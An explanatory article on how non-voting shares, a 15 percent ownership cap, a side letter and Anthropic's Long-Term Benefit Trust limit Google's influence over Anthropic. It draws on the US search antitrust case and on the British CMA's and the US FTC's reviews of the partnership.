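# Limits on Google's control over Anthropic: non-voting shares, ownership caps and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

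## How investors control companies, and how Google came to own part of Anthropic

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude models. Google, which develops the competing Gemini models, is one of its largest shareholders. Google held 13.4 percent of Anthropic when the company listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, according to the final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Google's shares carry no vote on ordinary company business, and Google has no seat on Anthropic's board.

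Developers of the most capable AI models decide when a new model is safe enough to release, who may use it and with what restrictions. A bad decision can harm people who never bought the product. An investor that could steer these decisions at Anthropic would influence its safety policy, and Google sells a competing product. Share terms, contracts and a trust limit what Google can do with its stake.

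### How Google became a shareholder

The relationship goes back to October 2022, when Google and Anthropic signed the first version of a side letter, a separate agreement that gives one investor rights beyond those attached to its shares. The fullest official account of what followed is *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), a decision by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British merger regulator. Google bought non-voting shares in several steps and lent Anthropic money through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares on agreed terms, in this case non-voting shares. It also agreed to supply Anthropic with computing power and to offer Claude to customers of its cloud platform, Vertex AI. By the listing, Google had put in about $33 billion, on Lichtenberg's figures, for a stake worth about $147 billion at the offer price. Google is in an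 odd position for a shareholder because it owns part of a rival, rents it the machines its models run on, and keeps a fee for reselling those models to many of the businesses that it wants to buy Gemini. Anthropic told investors that Google, Amazon and Microsoft “simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors.”

Such an owner might want Anthropic to release a model later or earlier, depending on where the model's profits come from. Suppose a new Claude model takes $100 of profit away from Gemini. Google gets back $13.40 through its shares, plus whatever it earns on chips and resale fees. By that calculation, it would prefer a later release. But if the model mostly wins business from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, or brings in new customers, Google gains through both its shares and its cloud business. It would then prefer an early release, perhaps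 earlier than Anthropic's safety staff would. Limits on Google's influence therefore have to withstand pressure both to delay releases and to hasten them.

### Shares, notes and percentages

Investors and regulators quote ownership percentages that do not all measure the same thing. In a company with 100 shares, the founders might hold 60, outsiders 30, and one investor 10. If every share has one vote, the investor has 10 percent of the votes.

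Suppose the investor's 10 shares are now non-voting. A non-voting share carries the same economic rights as an ordinary share but no vote, except where the law requires one. The investor still collects 10 percent of any dividend, but only 90 votes remain. The founders' 60 shares now carry two-thirds of the votes, up from 60 percent, even though the founders bought no more shares.

Suppose the investor also holds a note that converts into 10 new shares, and the staff hold options on another 15. Fully diluted ownership is the percentage an investor would have if all such notes and options had already become shares.

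| What one counts | Investor | Total | Percentage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares in issue today | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Shares after the note converts | 20 | 110 | 18.2% |
| Fully diluted shares | 20 | 125 | 16% |
| Votes today, if the investor's shares are non-voting | 0 | 90 | 0% |

An ownership cap is a contractual limit on the percentage one investor may hold, and its effect depends on which of these totals the contract uses. If the cap is 15 percent of shares in issue, the investor can convert enough of the note to get five new shares (15 of 105, or 14.3 percent), but a sixth would break the cap. If the total also includes the staff options, the investor can take eight (18 of 123, or 14.6 percent). The CMA used the fully diluted measure for Google's holding in August 2024, but redacted the figure.

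A cap also does little to restrain an investor who is free to waive it. Amazon, another large investor in Anthropic, holds notes that convert into shares only while its stake stays at or below 12 percent. Full conversion would take it to 23.6 percent, according to Lichtenberg. The ceiling limits conversion, not total ownership, since Amazon owned 14.6 percent at the listing. Amazon could have waived the ceiling for the listing but chose not to.

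### Routes from an investor to a release decision

At a Delaware company such as Anthropic, the board of directors is in charge of the business. It appoints the chief executive and leaves most daily decisions to managers. Shareholders do not ordinarily vote on whether to release a model, so an investor who wants one delayed, restricted to selected customers or released sooner has to influence the directors or managers. In UK merger law, the lowest level of control that can bring a deal under review is called material influence. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considers whether an investor can affect the company's policy, including its strategic direction and commercial objectives. An investor can have that ability with far less than half the votes.

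Shareholder votes influence a company's decisions indirectly. Shareholders elect directors and approve mergers and changes to the charter, the company's founding document. A shareholder with enough votes can install directors who favor a faster or slower release schedule, or remove directors who resist the change. A minority of votes is sometimes enough to block a decision. In Britain, a special resolution, which the law requires for certain major changes, needs 75 percent of the votes cast, so anyone with more than 25 percent of those votes can block it. The CMA also takes turnout into account. If the holders of only 60 percent of all votes take part, an investor with 16 percent of the total can block the resolution alone.

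Anthropic's board before the listing shows what a voting stake gives an investor. The board had seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous loops (2026). Common shareholders elected two directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, had the right to elect four. Investors with voting preferred shares (shares that usually have first claim on the money if someone buys the company) elected the remaining one. Google's shares were non-voting, so it had no say in any of the seven.

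A board seat brings an investor closer to control. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is a US Federal Trade Commission staff study of three partnerships: Google with Anthropic, Amazon with Anthropic, and Microsoft with OpenAI. According to the study, directors' usual duties include overseeing strategy, approving budgets and deciding on significant corporate changes. A director can demand a safety report before a launch, vote to delay the launch, or vote to dismiss a chief executive who refuses to wait. One vote in seven decides little by itself, but a charter can give a single director extra weight. According to loops, earlier versions of Anthropic's charter required matters on a confidential list to be approved either by 61 percent of the directors or by the one director whom the preferred shareholders had elected. On a full board of seven, that director's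 objection would have raised the number of votes needed from four to five.

A board observer may attend meetings and see board papers but may not vote. Microsoft had an observer at OpenAI until 2024. Through the observer, the observer's employer learns about planned launch dates, test results and internal worries about a model's behavior. A competitor with this information could time its own launch to come first. Managers who know that a competitor is reading their papers might hurry, or might write down less about the risks. Contracts can give an investor the same information even without an observer. The FTC staff found that the partnerships gave cloud companies confidential data on their partners' finances and model performance, including weekly revenue trends in one case.

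Contracts can also directly affect a model's release. The strongest clause is a veto, which forbids the company to act without the investor's consent. A consultation right is weaker, because managers may ignore the investor's opinion. Google has a consultation right that covers significant business issues. The FTC staff found that at least one of the three partnerships gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. They also found that at least one partnership, which they did not name, required the developer to offer models on its partner's cloud equivalent to those it sold itself, so it could not release a new model on its own before launching it there. The drafters presumably had sales in mind, but the clause would hinder a cautious rollout, in which a developer first offers a model only through its own service and watches how people use it.

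A supplier can influence a company that depends on it, even without a special clause. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, and so does running it for millions of users. A supplier who delivered late would delay the model, and one who rationed capacity would limit how many people could use it. A lender can have similar influence. The CMA gives the example of one who could threaten to withdraw a loan if the company does not pursue a particular policy.

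Conditions on funding can also have that effect, without the investor having to ask for anything. Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic in April 2026, with $30 billion of it dependent on milestones, Nolan (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*. Google can tie that $30 billion to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, though the targets are redacted in the published contract. A developer that holds back a finished model for three more months of safety tests delays the revenue from it, and so might miss a target.

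Google also depends on Anthropic, which has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. If Google withheld capacity, it would put its own sales and the value of its shares in Anthropic at risk. It is hard to judge how much this protects a developer. The FTC staff quote one cloud company that saw limited downside in building for its AI partner, because it could resell the equipment's capacity or use it internally. However, Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO* that suppliers' contractual rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

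The CMA may ask whether a company is less willing to pursue a strategy because it expects the strategy to cause conflict with an investor. This kind of influence would leave no letter or vote for an investigator to find, because managers drop the plan before anyone objects.

Formal power is also not always enough to control a company. OpenAI's board plainly had the authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on November 17, 2023. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and what Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, calls huge pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. People still dispute what happened inside the company.

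### The public benefit corporation and the Trust

Anthropic's legal form affects all of these routes, whoever the investor is. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those the company's conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose. That purpose is “the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...” according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus. Directors who delay a profitable release for safety reasons can cite this balancing duty.

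The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. It elects four of the seven directors through a special class of stock, but has no vote on other matters that go to stockholders generally. The trustees choose their own successors.

### What is open and what is closed

The formal limits on Google's control over Anthropic have been public in outline for some time. DatacenterDynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic*, which relays a New York Times account of court filings, reports that Google has no votes, board seats or observer rights and can own no more than 15 percent of the company. But Google also has a consultation right and supplies Anthropic with money, chips and customers. The question is therefore which routes to control are closed to Google, what instrument closes them, and which remain open.

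The type of legal document that sets a limit matters as much as the limit itself, because some documents are much easier to undo than others. A Delaware company generally needs board approval and a stockholder vote to make any charter change relevant here, and it must file the change with the state. Changing a side letter requires only the signatures of the companies that are party to it. Google and Anthropic signed theirs in October 2022 and had replaced it with a newer version by August 2024.

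## The 15 percent cap disclosed in the US search case

Google kept the size of its stake in Anthropic secret until March 2025, and outsiders underestimated it. That January, THE Journal's *Google Reportedly Investing $1 Billion in AI Startup Anthropic* (2025) put it at 10 percent.

The true figure became public in a lawsuit about internet search. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The US Justice Department and a group of states then proposed remedies, including one that would have forced Google to sell its shares in Anthropic. Anthropic opposed that remedy, and its lawyers had to describe Google's investment to the court.

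The public copies of these filings are redacted, but Anthropic's law firm sent an unredacted set to a newspaper that had been arguing for more public access to the case. The New York Times' *Inside Google's Investment in Anthropic* (2025) reported the terms. According to the filings, Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic and could own at most 15 percent. It had no voting rights, no board seats and no right to send a board observer. It was due to invest another $750 million in September 2025 through convertible debt that the two companies had agreed on in 2023.

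### What Anthropic told the court and what reporters added

Anthropic openly stated some of these terms in a February 2025 motion, which MLex's *Anthropic 'blindsided' by DOJ remedy proposal in Google case, US court told* (2025) summarizes. According to the motion, Google was a minority investor with non-voting shares, no board representation and no exclusive rights to Anthropic's products or innovations. The two percentages and the lack of an observer come from the Times reporters' reading of the unredacted copy. Later articles that repeat these details do not confirm them. The technology blogger Gruber (2026), for example, quoted the same Times passage fourteen months later.

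Anthropic had a motive to understate Google's influence, since a judge has less reason to remove an investor without control. But it made these statements to a federal court while the Justice Department was collecting evidence about Google's AI deals, so a false account of the share terms would have been easy to expose.

The judgment that the investment gives Google “little control” is the newspaper's own. The filings list formal rights that Google lacks, but that list cannot show whether Google has influence as a lender or chip supplier.

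Thurrott's *Google Quietly Acquired 14 Percent of Anthropic* dates the 15 percent maximum to a secret agreement in 2023 and says the $750 million would bring Google up to it. The Times dates only the note to 2023 and gives no date for the cap. MediaPost's *Google Plans To Invest More In Anthropic* says Google “cannot legally” own more than 15 percent, but no statute sets that limit. The two companies agreed to the cap and can agree to change it. The Times did not report which document contained the cap, so it is unclear from its article whether a change would have needed a stockholder vote or only the two companies' signatures.

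### How much Google could still buy

Suppose Anthropic has 100 shares and Google holds 14. The cap might seem to leave room for exactly one more. It leaves slightly more than that, because every new share Google buys also increases the total. After buying x new shares, Google holds 14 + x out of 100 + x, and the cap requires that

(14 + x) / (100 + x) ≤ 0.15

which gives x ≤ 1/0.85, or about 1.18 shares. Anthropic's funding round of March 2025 valued the company at $61.5 billion, so each of the 100 shares is worth $615 million. Google could have spent about $720 million before it reached the cap.

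If other investors buy 10 new shares first, Google's 14 shares make up only 12.7 percent of the company, and Google can buy about 2.94 more.

| New shares others buy first | Google's percentage before buying | New shares Google can buy | Cost at $615 million a share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 14.0% | 1.18 | $0.72 billion |
| 10 | 12.7% | 2.94 | $1.81 billion |
| 25 | 11.2% | 5.59 | $3.44 billion |

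So the cap limits Google's percentage stake but not the amount it can invest. An investor already at 15 percent can still take 15 percent of every later round, so if Anthropic raises $10 billion, Google can supply $1.5 billion of it. A higher share price also increases the amount Google can invest under the cap. The 1.18 shares that cost $720 million at a valuation of $61.5 billion would cost $4.1 billion at $350 billion. Google committed the first $10 billion of its April 2026 investment at that higher valuation, according to Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026). Google had invested a little over $3 billion by March 2025 and about $33 billion by the listing in November 2026, while its stake fell from 14 percent to 13.4 percent.

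The dollar amounts for 2025 are only an illustration, because the conversion price of the $750 million note was not public. At $615 million a share, $750 million buys 1.22 shares and takes Google to 15.04 percent, just over the cap. That makes Thurrott's version plausible, but the close fit may be luck. The 14 percent figure is presumably rounded. If the true stake was 13.5 percent, Google had room to spend almost $1.1 billion, and if it was 14.5 percent, only about $360 million. A note agreed in 2023 might also have converted at a lower price than new investors were paying in 2025. At half the price, $750 million would buy 2.44 shares and take Google to 16 percent. Google could not then have converted the whole note until others had bought about seven new shares.

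In that case Google would have remained Anthropic's creditor for the unconverted part, and a cap on shares does not by itself limit a lender's influence. The Times did not report whether the 15 percent counts only outstanding shares or also the shares that notes would convert into.

The cap matters less to who decides on a model's release than its prominence in the news suggests, because non-voting shares carry no votes in a board election, whether the holder owns 15 percent of the company or 40 percent. The cap does require other investors to hold at least 85 percent of the company, so Anthropic has other sources of equity if Google attaches unwelcome conditions to its money. It would also limit Google's voting power if its shares ever gained votes.

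By keeping Google's stake small, the cap also leaves Google with most of a competitor's interest in slowing Anthropic down, while denying it the votes to act on that interest. When Gemini loses $100 of profit to Claude, a 15 percent stake in Anthropic would return $15 to Google. A 50 percent stake would return $50, giving Google less reason to want Claude held back.

### Possible reasons for the terms

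The Times did not explain why the cap was 15 percent. The closest explanation in the filings is Anthropic's general aim of ensuring that no single tech giant owned or dominated it. This aim is believable because its founders Dario and Daniela Amodei had left OpenAI after disagreements over how it funded its technology and released it through Microsoft, its main investor. The aim explains why Anthropic wanted a cap and withheld votes, but it would fit a cap of 10 or 20 percent equally well. M.G. Siegler, who writes about technology and venture capital, called 14 percent a large stake and compared it with the roughly 20 percent that a venture firm usually wants when it leads a funding round. By that standard, the cap kept Google's share below an ordinary lead investor's, although Google was investing billions.

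The cap probably did not come from Section 203 of Delaware's corporation law, the most obvious of the other candidates in American law, even though both use 15 percent. Under Section 203, a stockholder who acquires 15 percent or more of a company's voting stock becomes an “interested stockholder” and generally cannot merge with the company for three years unless the board approved in advance. Google's shares do not vote in the election of directors, so Google could have owned 30 percent of Anthropic without holding any voting stock. Section 203 also applies by default only to companies that have listed their voting shares or have more than 2,000 stockholders of record, and Anthropic did not list until November 2026. Finally, an investor who may own “up to” 15 percent may reach the exact level at which the rule begins to apply. A lawyer trying to avoid the rule would choose a slightly lower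 number, such as the 14.99 percent in the companies' 2026 funding agreement, though the Times may have rounded. The statute did not require a 15 percent cap here, but it may have made the figure familiar to negotiators.

Merger-filing rules better explain the lack of votes. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the US antitrust authorities of large acquisitions and wait before completing them. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta's ruling on remedies, gives the 2025 filing threshold as $126.4 million. For share purchases, the Act covers voting securities, so an investor can buy non-voting shares without filing, and can hold a convertible note without filing until it converts the note into voting stock. Google invested more than $2 billion in Anthropic in 2023. If it had bought ordinary voting shares instead, it would probably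 have had to file first. The Act therefore gives an investor a reason to accept non-voting shares whatever the size of the stake, but nothing in it changes at 15 percent.

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, bars the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations above a certain size. Google and Anthropic both sell AI models, so a Google executive on Anthropic's board would have invited a legal challenge, which is a good reason for Google not to ask for a board seat. The ban applies regardless of how many shares an investor owns, and the section's text does not mention board observers.

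If these inferences are right, the two companies may have wanted the same terms for different reasons. Anthropic wanted independence, and Google wanted to invest large sums without a merger review. An investor that gave up votes mainly to avoid antitrust trouble might ask for them once the trouble had passed, and the terms would then last only if Anthropic refused. No public evidence shows that Google has asked, and the filings give only Anthropic's side.

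### The proposal to make Google sell

The Justice Department and the states filed their first full proposal on November 20, 2024. It would have banned Google from buying, investing in or working with companies that run services where people search for information, including AI products that answer queries. People familiar with the department's thinking told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Edge Singapore, that the provision was meant to cover Google's investment in Anthropic. The proposal would also have required Google to divest any existing interest in a company that controlled an AI product.

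The plaintiffs' concern was competition in search, not safety. Chatbots were beginning to answer questions that people used to type into Google, and the plaintiffs wanted to keep Google from extending its dominance in search to AI. The remedy would have been far more drastic than any limit in the companies' own agreements. It would have ended Google's ownership of Anthropic shares, and the ban on collaboration would have put Anthropic's supply of chips and cloud capacity at risk.

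Anthropic, which was not a party to the case, told the court in February 2025 that the proposal had “blindsided” it. Its lawyers argued that a forced sale would depress the company's market value and make it harder to raise capital. Google's 14 percent stake was worth about $8.6 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion. The argument has some force, because buyers who know that Google has to sell can demand a discount, and new investors would then be reluctant to pay more than the discounted price.

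According to Mintz (2025), a law firm's account of the case, Anthropic also argued that a forced sale would harm it and so add to the market power of its much larger rivals, the same injury that the plaintiffs wanted to repair. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Tries to Halt Government's Plans for Google* quotes Anthropic's warning of an “unjustified windfall” for OpenAI, Meta and “ironically Google itself,” since Google sells Gemini. Evidence at the later hearing supports part of this argument. OpenAI estimated that in December 2024 ChatGPT had about 85 percent of the US chatbot market, Gemini 7 percent and Claude 3 percent. Because Claude's share was so small, a remedy that weakened Anthropic would have been unlikely to make the market more competitive, unless a buyer for Google's shares provided as much money and computing power as Google did.

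Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement to the court that the company would “suffer grievous harm” if Google had to end the relationship. The Justice Department opposed admitting Brown's written testimony but did not object to a brief from Anthropic, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Opposes Anthropic Request To Enter Google Antitrust Battle*.

Anthropic had denied Google votes, board seats and observers and had capped its ownership, yet it asked the court to let Google remain an investor. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic wanted Google's capital and computing power without its control. The limits also strengthened the legal argument, because Anthropic could cite them as evidence that Google did not run the company.

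Brown's statement weakens the case that the limits made Anthropic independent. A company that would suffer grievous harm from losing an investor has a strong reason to keep that investor content, even if the investor has no votes. Brown was trying to persuade a judge and may have overstated the harm, but the dependence was real. Anthropic wrote in its motion that it had “committed extensively” to microchips made by Google and Amazon, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight*. The ownership cap and the lack of voting rights don't reduce that kind of dependence. Google's chips would give it more bargaining power than its shares if it ever wanted a say in a release decision.

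### From forced sale to no duty at all

On March 7, 2025, a few days before the Times article, the plaintiffs dropped their demand for a forced sale. Their revised proposal would let Google keep its existing AI stakes but require it to notify the authorities before making new investments. The Justice Department said that evidence from the case had changed its mind, and that a ban on AI investments could “cause unintended consequences in the evolving AI space,” as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Keep Anthropic AI Investment Under Antitrust Plan* (2025).

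The notification rule was still broad. Google would have had to report its intention to acquire “any interest in” a company that controlled a generative AI product, or to start or expand a partnership with one, and then wait 30 days after supplying all the information the authorities requested. The plaintiffs presented this as merger filing without the size thresholds. For Anthropic, the words “any interest” mattered more than the thresholds, which Google's investments already far exceeded. If those investments escaped the ordinary filing rules, it was because they were non-voting, and the new rule would have covered non-voting investments too.

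Such a notice would have let outsiders examine an investment agreement, including any consultation rights or conditions on funding, before it took effect. It would not have covered how Google used those rights afterward. For example, a Google executive could still have called Anthropic's managers about a launch date without telling anyone.

Anthropic opposed this version too and asked to take part in the hearing. Mehta refused on April 3, 2025. He reasoned that neither company had indicated that Google “wishes to make a future investment in Anthropic,” so the harm that Anthropic feared might never happen, according to MLex's *Anthropic denied leave to intervene in US DOJ Google search remedy case* (2025). This seems inconsistent with the $750 million due in September, although Mehta may have regarded a note agreed in 2023 as a past investment. Within about a year, Google did commit to a future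 investment, of $10 billion.

Anthropic could still file a brief as an outsider, and did so in May with two technology industry groups, Engine Advocacy and TechNet. Anthropic argued that advance notice would create a “significant disincentive” for Google to invest in smaller AI companies and would probably deter such investments altogether, Jody Godoy reported for Reuters. The second claim looks overstated. Companies already have to file and wait before buying large voting stakes, and they still buy them. A 30-day delay can hurt a startup that needs cash for chips, but it is unlikely to have stopped an investor with Google's money and motives.

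Mehta never ruled on that argument. In his decision of September 2, 2025, he rejected the notification rule because it did not fit the violation. Google had broken the law through exclusive contracts with phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers, without any unlawful acquisition or joint venture. A court in the Microsoft antitrust case had refused a similar but broader reporting duty for the same reason. Mehta noted that Google had invested in Anthropic, but he did not examine the cap or the share terms, and he made no finding about whether Google could influence the company. The ruling is therefore not evidence of whether the limits work.

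The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) followed on December 5. It took effect 60 days later and runs until February 2032. It contains no clause on Google's investments, so Google may keep its Anthropic shares and buy more without telling the plaintiffs in advance. The authorities could still sue over a particular investment under general merger law, but they would have to learn of it some other way. If Mehta had adopted the notification rule, Google would presumably have had to report its April 2026 commitment to Anthropic and wait before completing it.

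Some clauses do help Anthropic as a competitor. The judgment bars Google from paying phone makers or carriers to keep other companies' AI products off their devices. Claude appears to be covered, since the definition includes any such product that Google does not own. Google must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors. The definition of a competitor includes providers of general-purpose chatbots, so Anthropic could apply for the data despite Google's stake, if it met the security standards and showed a plan to compete in search.

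The case is now before the federal appeals court in Washington. In a July 2026 brief, the government challenged Mehta's decision to let Google keep sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports that the states want a ban on payments for default status. Google is asking the court to reverse the monopoly finding, and if it wins, the remedies will end too. The two sides have jointly asked for oral argument as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

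## The side letter and what regulators made of it

In 2024, the British merger regulator investigated whether Google could influence Anthropic, a question Judge Mehta did not have to decide in his later ruling. The regulator used contracts and internal documents that neither company has published, and most of what outsiders know about Google's side letter comes from the regulator's decision.

The CMA's formal inquiry opened on October 24, 2024, and ended on November 19, according to its case page, *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024). The CMA had already been questioning Anthropic since April, as part of a separate inquiry into Amazon's investment, and Google since June. It published the full text of its decision on December 24, after removing passages that the companies wanted to keep confidential.

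### The five elements and the side letter

The CMA divided the partnership into five elements:

- Google bought non-voting shares in Anthropic in several steps.
- Google lent Anthropic money through convertible notes.
- Google supplies computing capacity, both on its own AI chips, called TPUs, and on chips from other makers such as Nvidia. The arrangement is not exclusive, so Anthropic may also buy elsewhere.
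- Google offers Claude on Vertex AI under an agreement of March 2024, which is not exclusive either.
- Google holds certain additional rights, including the consultation right.

The additional rights come from the side letter. The CMA learned of them on April 18, 2024, eighteen months after the companies signed the first version, and only because it was looking into Amazon. The CMA lists three rights. One allows Google to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA removed its examples of such issues and the other two rights from the published text. Its summary adds that Google may "address" Anthropic on these issues, but does not specify whether that means the managers or the board.

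The published wording closely resembles a standard document in American venture capital, the management rights letter. The model version from the National Venture Capital Association, a trade body, entitles an investor without a board seat to consult with and advise management on significant business issues, including the annual operating plan. The investor may also inspect the company's books, receive the papers sent to directors, and address the board. Venture funds that manage pension money often ask for such a letter because it helps exempt them from some US pension rules.

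If Google's lawyers started from this model, the two hidden rights could be inspection of the books and access to board papers. The papers would give Google much of what a board observer learns, even though it has no observer. This is only a guess. Google competes with Anthropic, so Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to remove or narrow the clause on board papers.

Under the consultation right, Google could ask for a meeting if Anthropic held back a finished model for further tests and the delay counted as a significant business issue. Google could argue for an earlier release date, but nothing in the published wording requires Anthropic's managers to obtain its agreement. How seriously they take Google's advice depends on what else Google could do to them.

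### How an investor can have influence without votes

UK merger law applies only if two businesses cease to be distinct, meaning they come under common ownership or control, and the target is large enough in the UK. Material influence is enough to count as control.

An investor can have material influence without any votes, because the CMA looks at substance rather than legal form. Board seats, supply contracts, consultancy work, loans and the investor's reputation all count, and several weak sources of influence can be enough together. Reputation matters because if managers or other shareholders habitually follow an investor that knows the industry better than they do, its advice can affect decisions much as a vote would. Google was an obvious candidate for this kind of influence, since it had done AI research for years before Anthropic was founded.

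A supplier can also gain material influence through its contracts. In an earlier decision on Microsoft's partnership with Mistral, a French AI developer, the CMA explained that a contract for computing power or distribution could confer such influence if it made the developer so dependent that the supplier could affect its commercial policy. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA followed this approach in Google's case and focused on the fact that the agreements were non-exclusive.

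At this stage the CMA asks whether it "is or may be the case" that a merger has taken place, so a reasonable suspicion would have been enough for it to continue. It concluded that the evidence did not indicate that Google could exercise material influence. This finding is more informative than a failure to prove influence under a stricter standard would have been.

### Shares, board seats and advice

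The CMA first considered Google's shares. They carried no votes, and Google's notes would convert only into more non-voting shares, so a conversion would increase its economic interest without giving it any voting power. The next sentence of the decision describes something else the companies had agreed, but the CMA redacted the details. The sentence's position suggests another term about Google's shares. It may be the 15 percent cap, which became public four months later, but nothing in the published text confirms this.

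Google had no right to appoint directors. The CMA also examined whether Google could influence the board indirectly, through the trustees who elect some of its members. Anthropic confirmed that, to its knowledge, no trustee worked or had previously worked at Google. This addresses the most obvious connection, but the CMA relied on what Anthropic knew, and a trustee could have ties to Google other than employment. The published version omits the rest of the passage.

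The CMA accepted that a consultation right like Google's could, in principle, help an investor influence a company's commercial policy. It thought Google was unlikely to gain material influence from this right alone, partly because other investors held the same or similar rights and might want different things from Anthropic. If Google's letter did follow the venture capital model, that would explain why other investors had such rights.

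The argument works well when investors disagree. Google might want a new Claude model delayed because it would take customers from Gemini, while Amazon, which sells Claude through its Bedrock service, might want it immediately. Anthropic's managers would hear conflicting advice and could choose freely. But Google and Amazon both earn money when businesses use Claude on their clouds. If Anthropic proposed to withhold a popular model from most customers for safety reasons, both might object, and Anthropic would face more pressure than if only one investor had a right to consult. The CMA did not discuss this possibility, which lay outside its question about Google's own influence.

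The CMA's other reason was that it found no evidence of Anthropic deferring to Google's interests in practice. Anthropic had told the CMA that it does not consider the effects on its investors' businesses when setting its commercial strategy. Any company under investigation would be likely to say this, so the internal documents are better evidence. The CMA reviewed a significant volume of them from both companies and found no indication that Google was trying to influence Anthropic's commercial policy, or that Anthropic or its shareholders gave particular weight to Google's expertise in strategic decisions. The CMA added that Amazon and other investors had considerable expertise of their own.

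Documents may not record a conversation between two executives, but if Google had regularly pressed Anthropic to change its plans, some manager would probably have mentioned it in an email or a planning paper. Anthropic also supplied much of its evidence in answer to formal notices, and the CMA can fine companies that fail to comply with these.

The CMA considered one further factor in this part of its analysis but removed the whole paragraph about it from the published text. Readers therefore cannot check its reasoning on that factor, or judge whether the hidden rights in the side letter are more worrying than the CMA found them.

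### Computing power, distribution and money

The CMA regarded access to large amounts of computing power as critical to developing leading models. It found that Anthropic appeared to have arranged its supply to avoid depending on any one company. In 2023 Anthropic used Amazon as its primary cloud provider and bought some capacity from Google, though the published text omits both percentages. Customers could get Claude through Google's Vertex AI, through Amazon's Bedrock or directly from Anthropic. Anthropic was also still raising money from a range of investors.

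A second cloud supplier weakens the first one's threat to cut a developer off, but only to the extent that it can take over the work. Suppose a developer gets 60 percent of its capacity from one cloud company and 40 percent from another. If the smaller supplier cuts it off, the developer can still train models, but it has to slow down or serve fewer customers until it finds a replacement. Moving can take a long time. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes in its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later, according to the FTC staff study of AI partnerships. The CMA acknowledged that a non-exclusive contract does not rule out material influence.

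The CMA therefore returned to the internal documents, which showed frequent contact between Google and Anthropic. It described this contact as mostly technical and related to carrying out the computing and distribution agreements. Taken together, the documents did not indicate that Google's role as supplier or lender let it materially influence Anthropic's commercial policy.

The CMA also found that the agreements gave Google no such ability, for example by requiring its consent to particular actions. This is probably the most useful finding in the document for release decisions. The CMA had read the computing, distribution and funding contracts, and a clause letting Google veto a new model would have been hard to reconcile with that finding. Google therefore very likely had no contractual veto over Anthropic's releases in 2024.

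### No jurisdiction is not approval

The CMA concluded that it had no jurisdiction over the partnership "in its current form." Joel Bamford, who signed the decision, wrote on LinkedIn that the partnership did not meet the threshold for UK merger control, Computer Weekly reported. The CMA therefore did not examine the effect on competition, as it would have before approving a merger, and never decided whether Google's stake in a rival harms customers.

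Two other AI cases from September 2024, both described in Data Phoenix's *The CMA's investigation into the Google-Anthropic partnership is officially in Phase 1*, show the difference. The CMA decided that Microsoft's hiring of much of the staff of Inflection AI, a chatbot developer, counted as a merger, but cleared it because it would not substantially reduce competition. The CMA ended the Amazon inquiry because Anthropic's presence in the British market was too small, even though Amazon might have had material influence. Google's case is the only one of the three that the CMA closed because it found too little influence, which makes it the most relevant to Anthropic's independence.

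Google's case would also have failed the revenue test, because Anthropic's British revenue did not exceed £70 million. The CMA considered an alternative test, based on the companies' share of supply in Britain, but did not need to decide whether it was met because it had already found no material influence.

The CMA also asked a different question from the one that matters for safety. It asked whether Google could influence Anthropic's commercial policy, meaning its behavior in the market, which clearly includes a model's launch date, its price and the choice of customers. An investigator looking for commercial pressure would therefore probably have noticed Google pushing for an earlier or later launch, but might well have overlooked a discussion about which dangerous abilities Anthropic should test for, or what test result should stop a release. The published decision discusses neither subject.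 It is fairly good evidence that Google was not dictating launch plans in 2024, but much weaker evidence about the content of Anthropic's safety policy.

### The US study of AI partnerships

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was also studying the partnership around the same time. In January 2024 it sent orders to Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand information for a study without alleging that anyone has broken the law. The companies answered through September 2024, and the agency published its staff's report on January 17, 2025.

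The orders addressed release decisions more directly than the British decision did. They required each company to explain its influence over its partner and the two companies' dealings on strategic matters, including the launch, development and discontinuation of products. They also covered pricing, access to products and hiring, and required the companies to hand over any side letters.

The published answers are much less specific than the questions. The law requires the FTC to protect trade secrets, so its staff combined or anonymized most of what they learned. A typical finding concerns "at least one partnership," which could be any of the three. The British decision lets readers match some of these findings to Google.

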